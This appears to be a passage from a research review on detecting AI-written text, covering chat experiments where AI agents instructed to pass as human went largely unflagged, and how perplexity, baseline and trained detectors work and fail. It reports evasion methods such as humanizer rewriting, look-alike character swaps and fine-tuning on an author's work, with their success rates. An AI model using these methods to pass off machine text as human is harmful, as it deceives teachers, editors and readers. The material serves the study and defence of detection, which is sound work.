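In 1,572 judgments, the participants flagged 217 of 685 AI teammates (31.7 percent) and 245 of 887 human ones (27.6 percent), for a d' of 0.117. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the result is compatible with guessing. "Not sure" answers, which made up 16 percent of the total, count as failures to flag. Leaving them out raises both rates but hardly changes d'. In groups of two people and one AI agent, d' was 0.02 when the agent was argumentative and −0.07 when it was supportive.

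Participants did rate AI teammates as slightly less human than people, with averages of 5.10 and 5.40 on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. Yan and colleagues argue that there was no hidden group of skilled judges, because individual d' values clustered around zero. But each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to identify a skilled judge.

Yan and colleagues measured ten features of each teammate's messages. As Jakesch and colleagues had done with online profiles, they fitted one model to the participants' verdicts and another to whether each teammate was actually AI. The first model covers all the groups, and the second covers only the groups of two people and one agent. In the table, a positive number means teammates who scored higher on the feature were more likely to be flagged (first model) or to be AI (second model). A dash means the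 direction is uncertain.

| Feature of the messages | Participants flagged the teammate | Teammate was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational language | −0.24 | 2.38 |
| Positive tone | – | 1.13 |
| Varied vocabulary | – | 0.38 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | – | −1.40 |
| Slow replies | −0.21 | – |

Pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that explains nothing and 1 for one that predicts perfectly, was 0.018 for the model of the verdicts and 0.692 for the model of true identity. Yan and colleagues caution that this comparison is only descriptive, because the two models predict different things. It is easier to interpret a test on groups the identity model had not seen, where the features distinguished agents from people with an AUC of 0.983. Picking the member of each group that the model rated most likely to be an agent was correct in 95.3 percent of 149 groups, compared with a third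 for random guessing.

This suggests a template mismatch, since the messages contained ample evidence but participants relied on the wrong features. The agents used more conversational language than people did, but participants took it as a sign of a human. Participants also suspected teammates who replied quickly, and words like "fast" and "script" were typical of their explanations for flagging someone. But reply speed did not reliably distinguish agents from people in the mixed groups, and across all the groups the agents were, if anything, slower.

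However, these wrong weights explain very little of what participants decided. In terms of the lens model, R_D is high and R_P is very low, so the verdicts were either close to arbitrary or based on something that Yan and colleagues did not measure. Participants had not been watching for AI during the chat, so many may have had no working template and instead judged by whether they had liked and trusted the teammate. Their verdicts did match their ratings of trust and humanness more closely than they matched any measured feature of the messages.

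### Whether a person could have used the evidence

The statistical model had an advantage over the participants because it was trained on several hundred teammates already labeled as human or agent. It also worked on new groups, with new people and new conversations, but the agents in those groups followed the same two sets of instructions as the agents in the training data. Those instructions called for casual language, so the most revealing cue may be largely a product of the experiment. If other agents were less chatty than people, that cue would point the model toward the wrong answer.

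A participant could not have known whether the cue indicated a human or an AI. Someone who had learned from ordinary assistants that AI prose is formal would have had good reason to think a chatty teammate was human. The AUC of 0.983 therefore reflects how well a monitor already familiar with these agents could have identified them, and it overstates how well a newcomer could have done so. The procedure may also inflate the AUC slightly. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the identities within each group, the AUC averaged 0.585 instead of the roughly 0.5 expected by chance, but this bias is far too small to explain 0.983.

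The objection does not show that the messages lacked evidence. An AUC of 0.983 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between these agents and these people, regardless of who is judging. The model also used only ten crude measurements, while a participant could consider whether the arguments made sense or followed from what others had said. It is unknown how much of the evidence would carry over to different agents, or how quickly people could learn to use it.

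Yan and colleagues could have addressed the first point by training the model on some agents and testing it on others with different instructions, and the second by showing people labeled chats before they judged, but they did neither. In the Czech experiment with written passages, people who received feedback after every pair averaged only 65 percent correct, so a little practice might still leave people much less accurate than the statistical model.

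### Limits of short, anonymous chats

The partners in these experiments were strangers, and their chats were short. The average game in 2023 lasted a little over three minutes and contained nine messages. A judge can't check a stranger's story or compare the replies with how the person usually writes, as a friend or colleague could. *Who are you?* examines AI systems that imitate a particular individual, which anonymous chats don't test. The experiments also can't show whether people would do better over weeks of contact.

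The human partners may also have been poor examples of human conversation. Some of those on the public website pretended to be AI systems for fun, which makes people seem harder to recognize than they are. The paid participants had little at stake. The AI partners usually had instructions to pass as human, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how often assistants without such instructions would be mistaken for people.

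Finally, experimenters decide how many of the partners are AI systems. In the three-party test, one of the two partners is always an AI system, and in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, 44 percent of the judgments concerned an AI teammate. Nobody knows the proportion in an ordinary online discussion, and if it is lower than in these experiments, a smaller share of people's suspicions will be correct.

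## What automated text detectors measure

The statistical models that accurately identified chat partners were trained on labeled examples from the same experiments. Detectors for editors and teachers have a harder task because they must judge writing by people and AI systems that their developers may never have seen. Some score how predictable a text is, some compare its predictability with a baseline, and others are classifiers trained on labeled examples.

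### Absolute predictability

The simplest kind of detector runs a text through a language model, often a small, old one such as GPT-2, and records the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. It combines these probabilities into a perplexity and flags the text if the perplexity is below a threshold.

As a toy example, take the sentence "He put the kettle on" and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.8. "Kettle" gets a low probability because so many other objects could follow "He put the", while "on" gets a high one because little else is likely to come next. The product of the five numbers is 0.0000032, so

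perplexity = 0.0000032^(−1/5) ≈ 12.6.

If the sentence ended in "away", with a probability of 0.02, the perplexity would be about 26. A detector with a threshold of 20 would flag the first sentence and pass the second, though a real detector needs far more than five words. Some related scores instead use the model's ranking of possible words, for example by counting how often the writer chose the top-ranked word.

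Predictability often helps distinguish machine text from human text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.89 and 0.93 for perplexity detectors on two collections of answers to questions, where the median perplexity of machine-written answers was 24% to 45% of the human median. The difference was much smaller in 200 samples analyzed in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026). Perplexity averaged 30.2 for machine text (standard deviation 12.2) and 40.0 for human text (standard deviation 19.3), so the two overlapped heavily. The machine text was also harder to compress, which suggests that it was predictable without being repetitive.

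### Predictability compared with a baseline

Perplexity depends on subject and genre as well as on the writer. A standard legal clause is predictable no matter who writes it, while a machine-written story about a kettle that practices law is unpredictable. A second kind of detector therefore measures whether the words are more predictable than expected at that point in that text.

The calculation is easier to follow using surprise, the negative natural logarithm of a word's probability. The five words in "He put the kettle on" have surprises of 3.0, 3.9, 0.9, 4.6 and 0.2, with an average of 2.53. The model's probabilities also give the expected surprise at each position before the word is known. If the expected values are 4.5, 4.0, 1.5, 5.0 and 0.8, their average is 3.16, and the actual surprise is 80 percent of the expected surprise. The writer therefore chose more predictable words than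 the model would pick at random from its own predictions. Replacing "on" with "away" raises the figure to 103 percent.

Suppose a legal clause's average surprise and expected surprise are both 1.0. The first kind of detector would rate the clause as very suspicious because its perplexity is only 2.7, but the ratio of the two surprise values is 1.0, which is unremarkable.

Fast-DetectGPT works much like this example, except that it divides the difference between actual and expected surprise by the amount that surprise normally varies. Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the surprise of the text by the "cross-perplexity", a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A lower ratio indicates machine text (*CrisisFake*, 2026).

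### Classifiers trained on examples

Developers usually build a classifier from an existing language model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. They add a component that turns this list into a score, then adjust the system's weights to reduce its errors on texts labeled as human-written or machine-written. This further training is called fine-tuning.

What a detector learns to recognize depends largely on its training examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were essays, the classifier could succeed by learning to recognize essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a precaution against this called "synthetic mirrors", which are machine texts made to correspond to human ones. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that for Pangram 4, a language model reads a human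 text and writes a new one on the same topic. The training data also include human texts that a model has partly edited. The developer, also named Pangram, searches large collections of human writing for texts that its detector wrongly flags as machine-written, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector.

According to the newsletter Ahead of AI, a classifier's score estimates a probability relative to the training examples, not the general chance that AI wrote the text. A score of 90 on an essay therefore does not mean that nine out of ten such essays in a particular school are machine-written.

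*Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026), by three of Pangram's researchers, states that the company's detector does not use perplexity or any hand-chosen features. That leaves open what the detector has learned from its training examples, and it could still have learned to use predictability.

### The missing denominator

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that many trained classifiers rely on predictability, and that this explains both their false alarms and their misses. The argument starts from the likelihood ratio, p(text | AI) / p(text | human), which is the best possible score. A detector of absolute predictability uses only the text's probability under some reference model, which roughly approximates the numerator, and has no estimate of the denominator.

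Suppose an AI system and a person writing an essay each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a particular conventional, formal sentence. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. Now suppose the AI system has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing an odd sentence, and the person has a 1 in a billion chance. The ratio is 100, which is strong evidence of AI, yet a predictability score ranks the conventional sentence as far more machine-like. The ratio's denominator, the chance that a person would write the sentence, also depends on whose writing is considered, as Schnell notes.

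Smirnov found this pattern in a classifier built on ELECTRA, a small language model. The classifier gave formal essays by human students a median score of 0.995 out of 1 for AI authorship, and gave unusually unpredictable machine text a median of 0.105. Current AI systems seldom write so unpredictably. Between 74 and 98 percent of the output from 2025 commercial systems had lower perplexity than the median text by a professional writer.

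Smirnov also compared formal and informal human writing using scores that need no training. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a random formal text as more machine-like than a random informal one. A value of 0.5 means either text is equally likely to rank higher.

| Score | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Average log of the word's rank | 0.907 |
| Share of words the model ranked first | 0.870 |
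| Average surprise | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The two scores with a baseline do not penalize formal writers, because the baseline partly replaces the missing denominator. However, Fast-DetectGPT tends to rank informal writers as more machine-like.

In a more direct test, Smirnov started with absolute predictability and gradually restored the baseline, and the preference fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Smirnov then used a language model trained on human writing as the denominator. The AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for separating AI text from New York Times journalism, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for separating it from student essays. These figures use the best weight for the denominator, so they may be too optimistic, but the increases are what one would expect if the argument is right.

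A baseline does not guarantee good detection. At the same false-alarm rate, Binoculars caught 15.9 percent of the text from generators new to Smirnov's classifier, while the classifier's representation caught 96.6 percent. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared Binoculars with an open classifier from Pangram. Both caught about 72 percent of fully machine-written English text from RAID, a large benchmark, but on texts that people had written together with AI, Binoculars caught 34 percent and the classifier 94 percent.

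*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports an AUC of 0.217 for Binoculars. Either AI text tended to score higher than human text on that material, the reverse of what Binoculars expects, or the researchers forgot that low scores indicate AI, in which case the true AUC would be 0.783.

### What fine-tuning adds

Smirnov's claim about trained classifiers goes further than the argument about likelihood ratios, because a classifier is trained on human examples and could estimate the denominator from them. To test whether it does, Smirnov divided the classifier's evidence into two parts.

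A language model represents each text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Before any fine-tuning, Smirnov drew a line in this space from the average human text toward the average AI text. Predictable texts tended to lie toward the AI end, so Smirnov called the line a typicality axis. A text's position along this axis is the inherited reading, which the classifier gets from the original model. The residual is what fine-tuning adds at right angles to the axis.

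On text from generators outside the training data, the inherited reading alone had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86, close to the whole classifier's 0.84. The residual had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60, so most of what the classifier learned during fine-tuning was specific to the generators in its training data. Similarly, a simple classifier using the original model's representation achieved about three-quarters of the fine-tuned classifier's advantage over guessing.

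Another test compared human and AI texts that had the same inherited reading. The classifier's AUC on new generators dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, so it had relied mostly on that reading to tell those texts apart. Its AUC on familiar journalism stayed at 0.99, which shows that it had learned other cues for that material.

However, "typicality" may be too strong a name for the axis. When Smirnov instead compared texts with the same perplexity under an outside model, the AUC barely changed (0.83). Smirnov therefore calls perplexity a "lossy proxy" for the internal quantity. The axis is related to predictability, but a teacher could not work out an essay's classifier score from its perplexity.

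### Changing a text's predictability

Smirnov also changed the predictability of texts to see whether the classifier's scores would change. Of 100 machine-written samples that the classifier had caught, 86 passed as human after Smirnov made them less predictable. Their authorship had not changed, so the classifier must have been responding to something else.

By contrast, minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native English speakers raised the AI score by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as in writing that was already fluent. Edits to clean journalism had almost no effect, so editing alone did not cause the increase. In a test that varied predictability and formality separately, predictability influenced the score 2.6 to 8.6 times as much as formality did, depending on the detector, although the test used only 102 texts.

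Moderately unusual machine text may pass, but the classifier flags text as AI again when it is heavily corrupted or extremely unpredictable. The classifier therefore behaves somewhat like the two-threshold monitor in signal detection theory, which flags scores at both extremes.

At least some of the false alarms have a simpler explanation. The human examples in the main training collection were informal answers to questions, so the classifier may have learned to treat formal prose as machine-written. Smirnov tested a detector that used only short sequences of letters and never calculated predictability, and it flagged 90 percent of the New York Times articles. Smirnov accepts that the false alarms have several causes, but notes that this detector, unlike the others, did not rank formal essays above unpredictable machine text. The main classifier also flagged 72 percent of a collection of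 scripted dialogue, which was absent from its training data but highly predictable.

### The claimed trade-off

If typicality is the main cue that carries over to new generators, and formal human writing is also typical, then detectors seem unable to catch text from new generators without also wrongly flagging the work of many formal writers.

Smirnov proves a version of this for detectors that use only typicality. The argument is the same as Garland's about students who write like an AI system, except that it uses the total variation distance between typicality scores instead of between whole texts.

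At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the text from new generators, the ELECTRA classifier also flagged 69 percent of formal human writing from unfamiliar sources, compared with 13 percent when the human writing came from the same domain as the AI text. Smirnov tried to train the classifier not to depend on typicality, but one attempt reduced the AUC on new generators from 0.94 to 0.36 without protecting formal writers. The share of human writing flagged also depends on the threshold. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of familiar AI text, the same classifier flagged only 5.5 percent of formal student essays.

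Smirnov reports a correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and performance on new generators across 56 deployed detectors. The comparison excludes 20 detectors that did badly on both measures. Excluding them makes the trade-off look stronger than it is, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Typicality is also unreliable for new systems. The inherited interpretation of typicality did no better than chance at distinguishing 2025 commercial AI text from New York Times journalism, with AUCs between 0.25 and 0.50. At the low end, it usually ranked the journalism as more machine-like than the AI text.

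The proof also allows a detector that uses other evidence to do better. The only remedy that worked for Smirnov was adding formal human writing to the training data. A few dozen examples reduced a simple classifier's false alarms without hurting its performance on new generators. The examples have to cover every group of writers, because protecting one group sometimes increased false alarms for another.

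### Commercial detectors

Smirnov relies largely on evidence from public detectors and does not name GPTZero or Pangram, which very rarely mistake formal human prose for AI writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran both on essays that applicants to an American master's program had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero confidently labeled 0.1 to 0.3 percent of each year's essays as AI-written, and Pangram labeled 0.1 percent or less. The rates rise to between 0.6 and 2.8 percent if "mixed" labels count as flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, found that Pangram flagged almost none of the economics papers from 2022, which are at least as formal as the essays.

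Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, looked for false alarms in posts and comments from LessWrong, an online discussion forum. Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 pre-2020 passages that Ruby had picked as likely to trigger it, so the false alarm rate for such passages is probably below 0.25 percent.

These results are evidence against the trade-off only if the detectors also catch machine text, which they do. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 percent of fully AI-written documents with no false alarms. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

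A comparison by Visokay and colleagues is more informative because it tests two classifiers from the same developer. On 20,100 web pages from before 2022, the open Pangram classifier flagged 1,593 pages and the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 caught about 87 percent of the machine text (calculated from the published overlap) and the open classifier caught 72 percent. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and misses, so Pangram 4 must have a better template.

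Visokay and colleagues also compared the false alarms of Binoculars and the open classifier on 1.77 million older English pages. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance. If both were mistaking the same typical prose for AI, their errors should have overlapped more. But Binoculars corrects for predictability, and many of the classifier's false alarms seemed to come from website templates, so the comparison is weak evidence about formal essays.

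These results show that the trade-off is not universal. Pangram searches for false alarms and adds them to its training data, which is a large-scale version of the remedy that worked for Smirnov. It remains uncertain how well commercial detectors handle generators that are new to them. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims in its abstract that the new version generalizes better than earlier ones. However, users generally cannot tell which systems contributed to the training data, and a developer who regularly adds new systems needs less generalization. In Smirnov's experiments, 10 to 15 labeled texts of each kind from the new source were enough for a simple classifier to outperform the fine-tuned one.

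### Assistant style and machine authorship

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors flagged texts by post-trained models far more often than texts by base models. Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2 percent of the base models' texts, while GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 percent.

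Machines wrote both kinds of text, so the detectors must be measuring something more than machine authorship. They mainly measure how closely a text matches the style that post-training gives to assistants. This is a sensible measure for editors and teachers, since nearly all the machine text they receive comes from assistants, but a low score does not show that a person wrote the text.

The training data probably account for much of this. Masrour and colleagues examined held-out samples from the collection used to train Pangram 3.3.2, in which the AI texts came from 26 versions of models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The detector's internal states grouped these texts by the company behind the model, even though the training labels did not identify the company. A simple classifier using those states identified the correct model family, out of six, 91 percent of the time. The detector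 thus appears to have learned several related company styles, and a base model is unlikely to write in any of them.

The typicality account would also predict some of these misses. If post-training makes a model use more typical words, a base model's text should be less predictable, and a detector that relies on predictability should be more likely to classify it as human. The base-model result alone doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from predictability rather than from other features of assistants' prose.

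The same template can cause a text to be flagged even when its ideas came from a person. Ronacher says that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram labels their posts entirely AI, though they do not feel that the posts are. If the assistant supplied most of the wording, the detector has measured the prose correctly, but its label does not show who came up with the ideas.

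Base-model text does contain evidence of its origin. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could tell base models from one another with accuracies of about 82 to 98 percent. If a classifier separates equal numbers of texts from two base models with 98 percent accuracy, the total variation distance between the models is at least 0.96. Any body of human writing must then differ from at least one of the two models by 0.48 or more. At least some of the misses therefore look like a template mismatch. The useful cues may differ between base models, though, so a detector might need labeled examples from each.

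## Tests of text detectors on imitative, rewritten and degraded text

Base models can produce text that reads unlike an assistant's, but people can also get such text from an assistant by asking it to imitate a particular author, putting its output through a rewriting tool, or introducing errors into it. Researchers have tested detectors on all three kinds of text, with ordinary assistant output as the baseline.

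### Ordinary output and caps on false alarms

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from product reviews to novels. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers then tested 2025 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognize GPT-2.

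A score of 0.9 means different things on different detectors, so comparing them at a shared threshold would be unfair. Jabarian and Imas instead start from a "policy cap", the highest false-alarm rate that a user will tolerate. They adjust each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compare how much AI text the detectors miss. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 4's passages that each commercial detector missed.

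| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Originality.ai | 23.0 | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Pangram was the best detector at every cap on the false-alarm rate, but the second-best detector changed twice as the cap was loosened. GPTZero gave most passages a score near 0 or 1, and about 14 human passages apparently shared the top score with nearly all the AI text. Its threshold could therefore flag all of these passages or none. Flagging them produced a false-alarm rate of 0.71 percent, which exceeded the first cap but not the second. Originality.ai's scores were more spread out, so it caught more AI text at each looser cap.

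This version of GPTZero would thus be useless to a college that tolerates one false accusation in 200 honest essays, but a college that tolerates one in 100 might prefer it to Originality.ai. But Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the comparison, so they could produce more false alarms on other people's writing. The GPT-2 classifier missed more than 90 percent of the AI passages even with a 10 percent cap on false alarms.

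### Imitations of particular authors

Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It took 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, split equally among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read samples of an author's work and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a short, plain request.

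| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Fiction only | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Blogs only | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Scientific writing only | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

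Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because every AI passage was entirely machine-written. Counting it as a catch would reduce Pangram's misses to 18 and GPTZero's to 26. It would have added no false alarms in this test, since neither detector labeled a human passage mixed. But counting mixed verdicts as AI did increase false alarms on the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, especially Pangram's.

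Each result for a single model within a genre is based on only 33 texts. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33 to 65 percent. GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33, but the difference is too small to show that GPTZero is better at this task. There is stronger evidence that scientific imitations are hard to detect in general, because each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the 99 tested. Epoch AI does not explain why. Perhaps scientific prose is so conventional that a model needs to change little to match a particular scientist.

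At least some of the imitations still contained evidence of machine authorship that a detector could use. Originality.ai missed 27 of GPT-5.5's imitations and Pangram missed five, so Pangram must have caught at least 22 that Originality.ai missed, without flagging any human passage. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also suggests that each model keeps a recognizable style when it imitates people. It recommends checking imitations for copied phrases, since a text may look human only because it reuses the author's sentences.

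Detectors miss far more imitations when a model has been trained on an author's work than when it has only been shown examples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram detected 97 percent of the prompted imitations and GPTZero detected 91 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, Pangram detected 3 percent of its texts and GPTZero detected none. Neither detector flagged any of the human texts. Fine-tuning apparently removed much of the assistant style that these detectors rely on, which would also explain why they miss so much text from base models.

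### Rewriting tools

Companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human writing. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and sorted them into three tiers by output quality. Tools in the lowest tier added spelling mistakes, made-up citations and sometimes nonsensical sentences. All three researchers work for Pangram, and their own detector did best in their tests.

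Those tests used only the top tier of rewriting tools, whose changes were considered the hardest to see. The texts were AI-written student essays, and each detector's threshold allowed 5 percent false alarms. After rewriting, GPTZero's detection rate fell from 99.7 to 60.0 percent and that of Binoculars from 94.2 to 28.2 percent. The Pangram researchers' detector fell only from 100 to 98.3 percent. A version trained without rewritten text still caught 95.7 percent, so training on such text made little difference at this threshold.

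Retraining seems to make more difference at the default threshold, where it raised the hit rate on rewritten essays from 73 to 97 percent but also raised the false alarm rate from 0.3 to 3.4 percent. In signal detection terms, the retrained detector was slightly better at telling the essays apart (d' rose from about 3.4 to 3.8) and flagged them on much weaker evidence (the criterion c fell from 1.08 to about −0.07).

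Jabarian and Imas, who have no stake in Pangram, found a similar ranking when they ran their AI passages through one commercial humanizer. Depending on the genre and the model, Pangram missed at most 5 percent of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai missed 2 to 21 percent and GPTZero missed 26 to 77 percent.

A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested a different humanizer against Pangram and GPTZero in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They started with 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash revise or replace each one. Pangram 3.2 missed 14 to 19 percent of the resulting texts, and GPTZero missed 38 to 44 percent. After the humanizer rewrote these texts, both detectors missed at least 96 percent. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

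*DAMAGE* had put an earlier version of this tool in the lowest tier, so the 2025 detector tests did not cover it. The tool's success may also have been short-lived or limited to abstracts. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The tool came last, with an average estimated probability of human authorship of 0.13, compared with 0.96 for the leading tool. The two tests used different texts and may have used different settings and detectors, so neither gives a stable measure of the tool. The leaderboard also lacks comparable human texts, so its scores do not measure false alarms.

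Rewriting can introduce factual errors that an informed reader might notice even when the style passes a detector. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting. Depending on the tool, 35 to 65 percent of the documents that contained any of these had at least one changed or dropped. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but numbers and names alone changed in 11 to 58 percent of documents. These rates are approximate because a program did the checking and only AI systems validated it.

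### When paraphrasing helps the detector

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a classifier caught all of the machine-written texts in their original form and 95 percent after Mistral-7B, a small language model, was asked to make them sound more human. The classifier was built on RoBERTa, another small language model, and its average detection score for the texts fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491. According to the paper's abstract, the rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but these results do not support that.

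The variety of verbs did increase after rewriting. Distinct verbs made up 77 percent of all verbs before rewriting and 92 percent afterward, compared with 57 percent in human texts, so by this measure the rewriting made the text less human. However, the rewritten texts contained only about 18 verbs each, compared with about 50 in machine text generally, and shorter texts tend to repeat fewer words. The classifier also flagged 76 percent of human academic abstracts, so its high hit rate after rewriting is weak evidence that it detected anything specific to machine text.

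Other experiments provide better evidence that paraphrasing can make machine-written text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine*, light rewriting by a small model raised the detectors' AUC in nine of ten comparisons. The paper says that the AUC never fell, but its own results include a drop from 0.990 to 0.951. The suggested reason for the increases is that the rewriting model adds patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting that deliberately introduced imperfections reduced the detectors' hit rates to between 65 and 92 percent.

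*RAID* (2024), a benchmark paper, found that paraphrasing raised Originality.ai's hit rate from 85.0 to 96.7 percent but lowered that of GLTR, a simple detector based on how predictable a text is, from 62.6 to 47.2 percent. It suggests that paraphrasing helps a detector when it makes a text more like the detector's training data.

Wang and colleagues found that the same rewriting had opposite effects on one set of texts. They had language models reword 92 passages by US federal agencies, using a deliberately stereotyped assistant style. An open humanizer then rewrote these drafts. The table gives each detector's AUC against the human originals. Jev is a general-purpose model for making decisions, and the researchers simply asked it who had produced the text.

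| Detector | AI-styled drafts | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to recognize but easier for the two detectors that measure predictability against a baseline. Before humanizing, those two detectors did worse than chance on the 38 passages reworded by models from 2026, with AUCs of 0.39 and 0.37. They tended to rate the stereotyped drafts as more human than the originals, although Jev could identify the drafts. The reason is uncertain, though Wang and colleagues ruled out line breaks.

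The drafts are an unusual kind of machine text because they began as human writing. Jev also wrongly flagged 24 percent of the human originals at a threshold of 0.5. But its AUC of 0.86 shows that considerable evidence of machine writing survived the rewriting. The expert readers who recognized paraphrased news articles must also have found some such evidence.

### Swapped characters and misspellings

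Some letters in other alphabets look the same as Latin ones. The Cyrillic "а", for example, is indistinguishable from the Latin "a" on most screens, but computers store it as a different character. A language model may split a word containing such a letter into several rare tokens, so the detector assigns a very low probability to text that looks normal to a reader.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, machine text with some letters replaced by letters from another alphabet evaded the RoBERTa classifier in up to 41 percent of cases. Standard character normalization had no effect because it does not convert letters between alphabets. Adding a conversion table reduced evasion to 2 percent.

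In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) report an even larger effect on Binoculars. At a threshold allowing 0.1 percent false alarms, it caught 75.5 percent of unedited machine texts but only 4.2 percent of those with look-alike letters. Cleaning the texts raised the second figure to 56.3 percent and added no false alarms among 7,521 human documents. The two groups of machine texts had only about 50 texts each and contained different texts, so the remaining gap may not be due to the letters.

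A detector can also learn to treat such damage as a sign of machine writing. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa, which caught 83 percent of machine texts overall but 99 percent of those with look-alike letters or invisible characters, presumably because such characters were common in its machine-written training examples and rare in the human ones. A detector that relies on this cue could wrongly flag human writing, since people can pick up invisible characters by copying text from a web page.

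Ordinary spelling mistakes have less effect on most detectors. *RAID* tested detectors on the same machine texts with and without added misspellings, at a threshold allowing 5 percent false alarms. The misspellings lowered the hit rate by 1.4 percentage points for GPTZero, 1.6 for Binoculars and 6.4 for Originality.ai. The exception was an old classifier trained on GPT-2 output, which lost 17.2 points.

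Text length helps explain why one mistake has so little effect on detectors. A misspelling that roughly triples the perplexity of a four-token text raises the perplexity of a 300-token text by only about 1.5 percent. Judging by the conversation experiments, people seem to give spelling more weight than detectors do.

### Surface damage and changes of style

These departures differ partly in what a detector's developer can do about them. A program can change Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones without knowing anything about the author, and the substitution itself exposes the text if few people write that way. A paraphrase has no correct form for a program to restore, and each of its sentences may be one a person could have written. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, cleaning did not improve detection of paraphrased texts or texts with synonyms swapped in. Binoculars caught 45.9 percent of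 the paraphrased texts and 14.5 percent of those with synonyms.

Detection also tends to fall as the style changes more thoroughly. Pangram caught nearly all plainly prompted text and about 90 percent of prompted imitations, but almost nothing from models fine-tuned on an author's work. These figures come from separate experiments with different versions of Pangram, so they support only a rough ranking. But a crude synonym swap can weaken a predictability detector more than a full paraphrase does, and some paraphrases make a text easier to identify.

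### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

A detector can score well on a benchmark by relying on formatting that has nothing to do with whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that human texts in several scientific collections had kept the line breaks of the original PDF files, while the machine texts were unbroken blocks. Changing only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts reversed 20 to 27 percent of one public detector's correct decisions.

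Benchmarks also become outdated. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) points out that the RAID collection covers 11 text generators and 11 kinds of edit from 2024. *RAID* warned that developers would come to specialize in whatever it tested, even without training on its examples. A high score is therefore good evidence that a detector handles those edits, but weaker evidence that it handles anything new.

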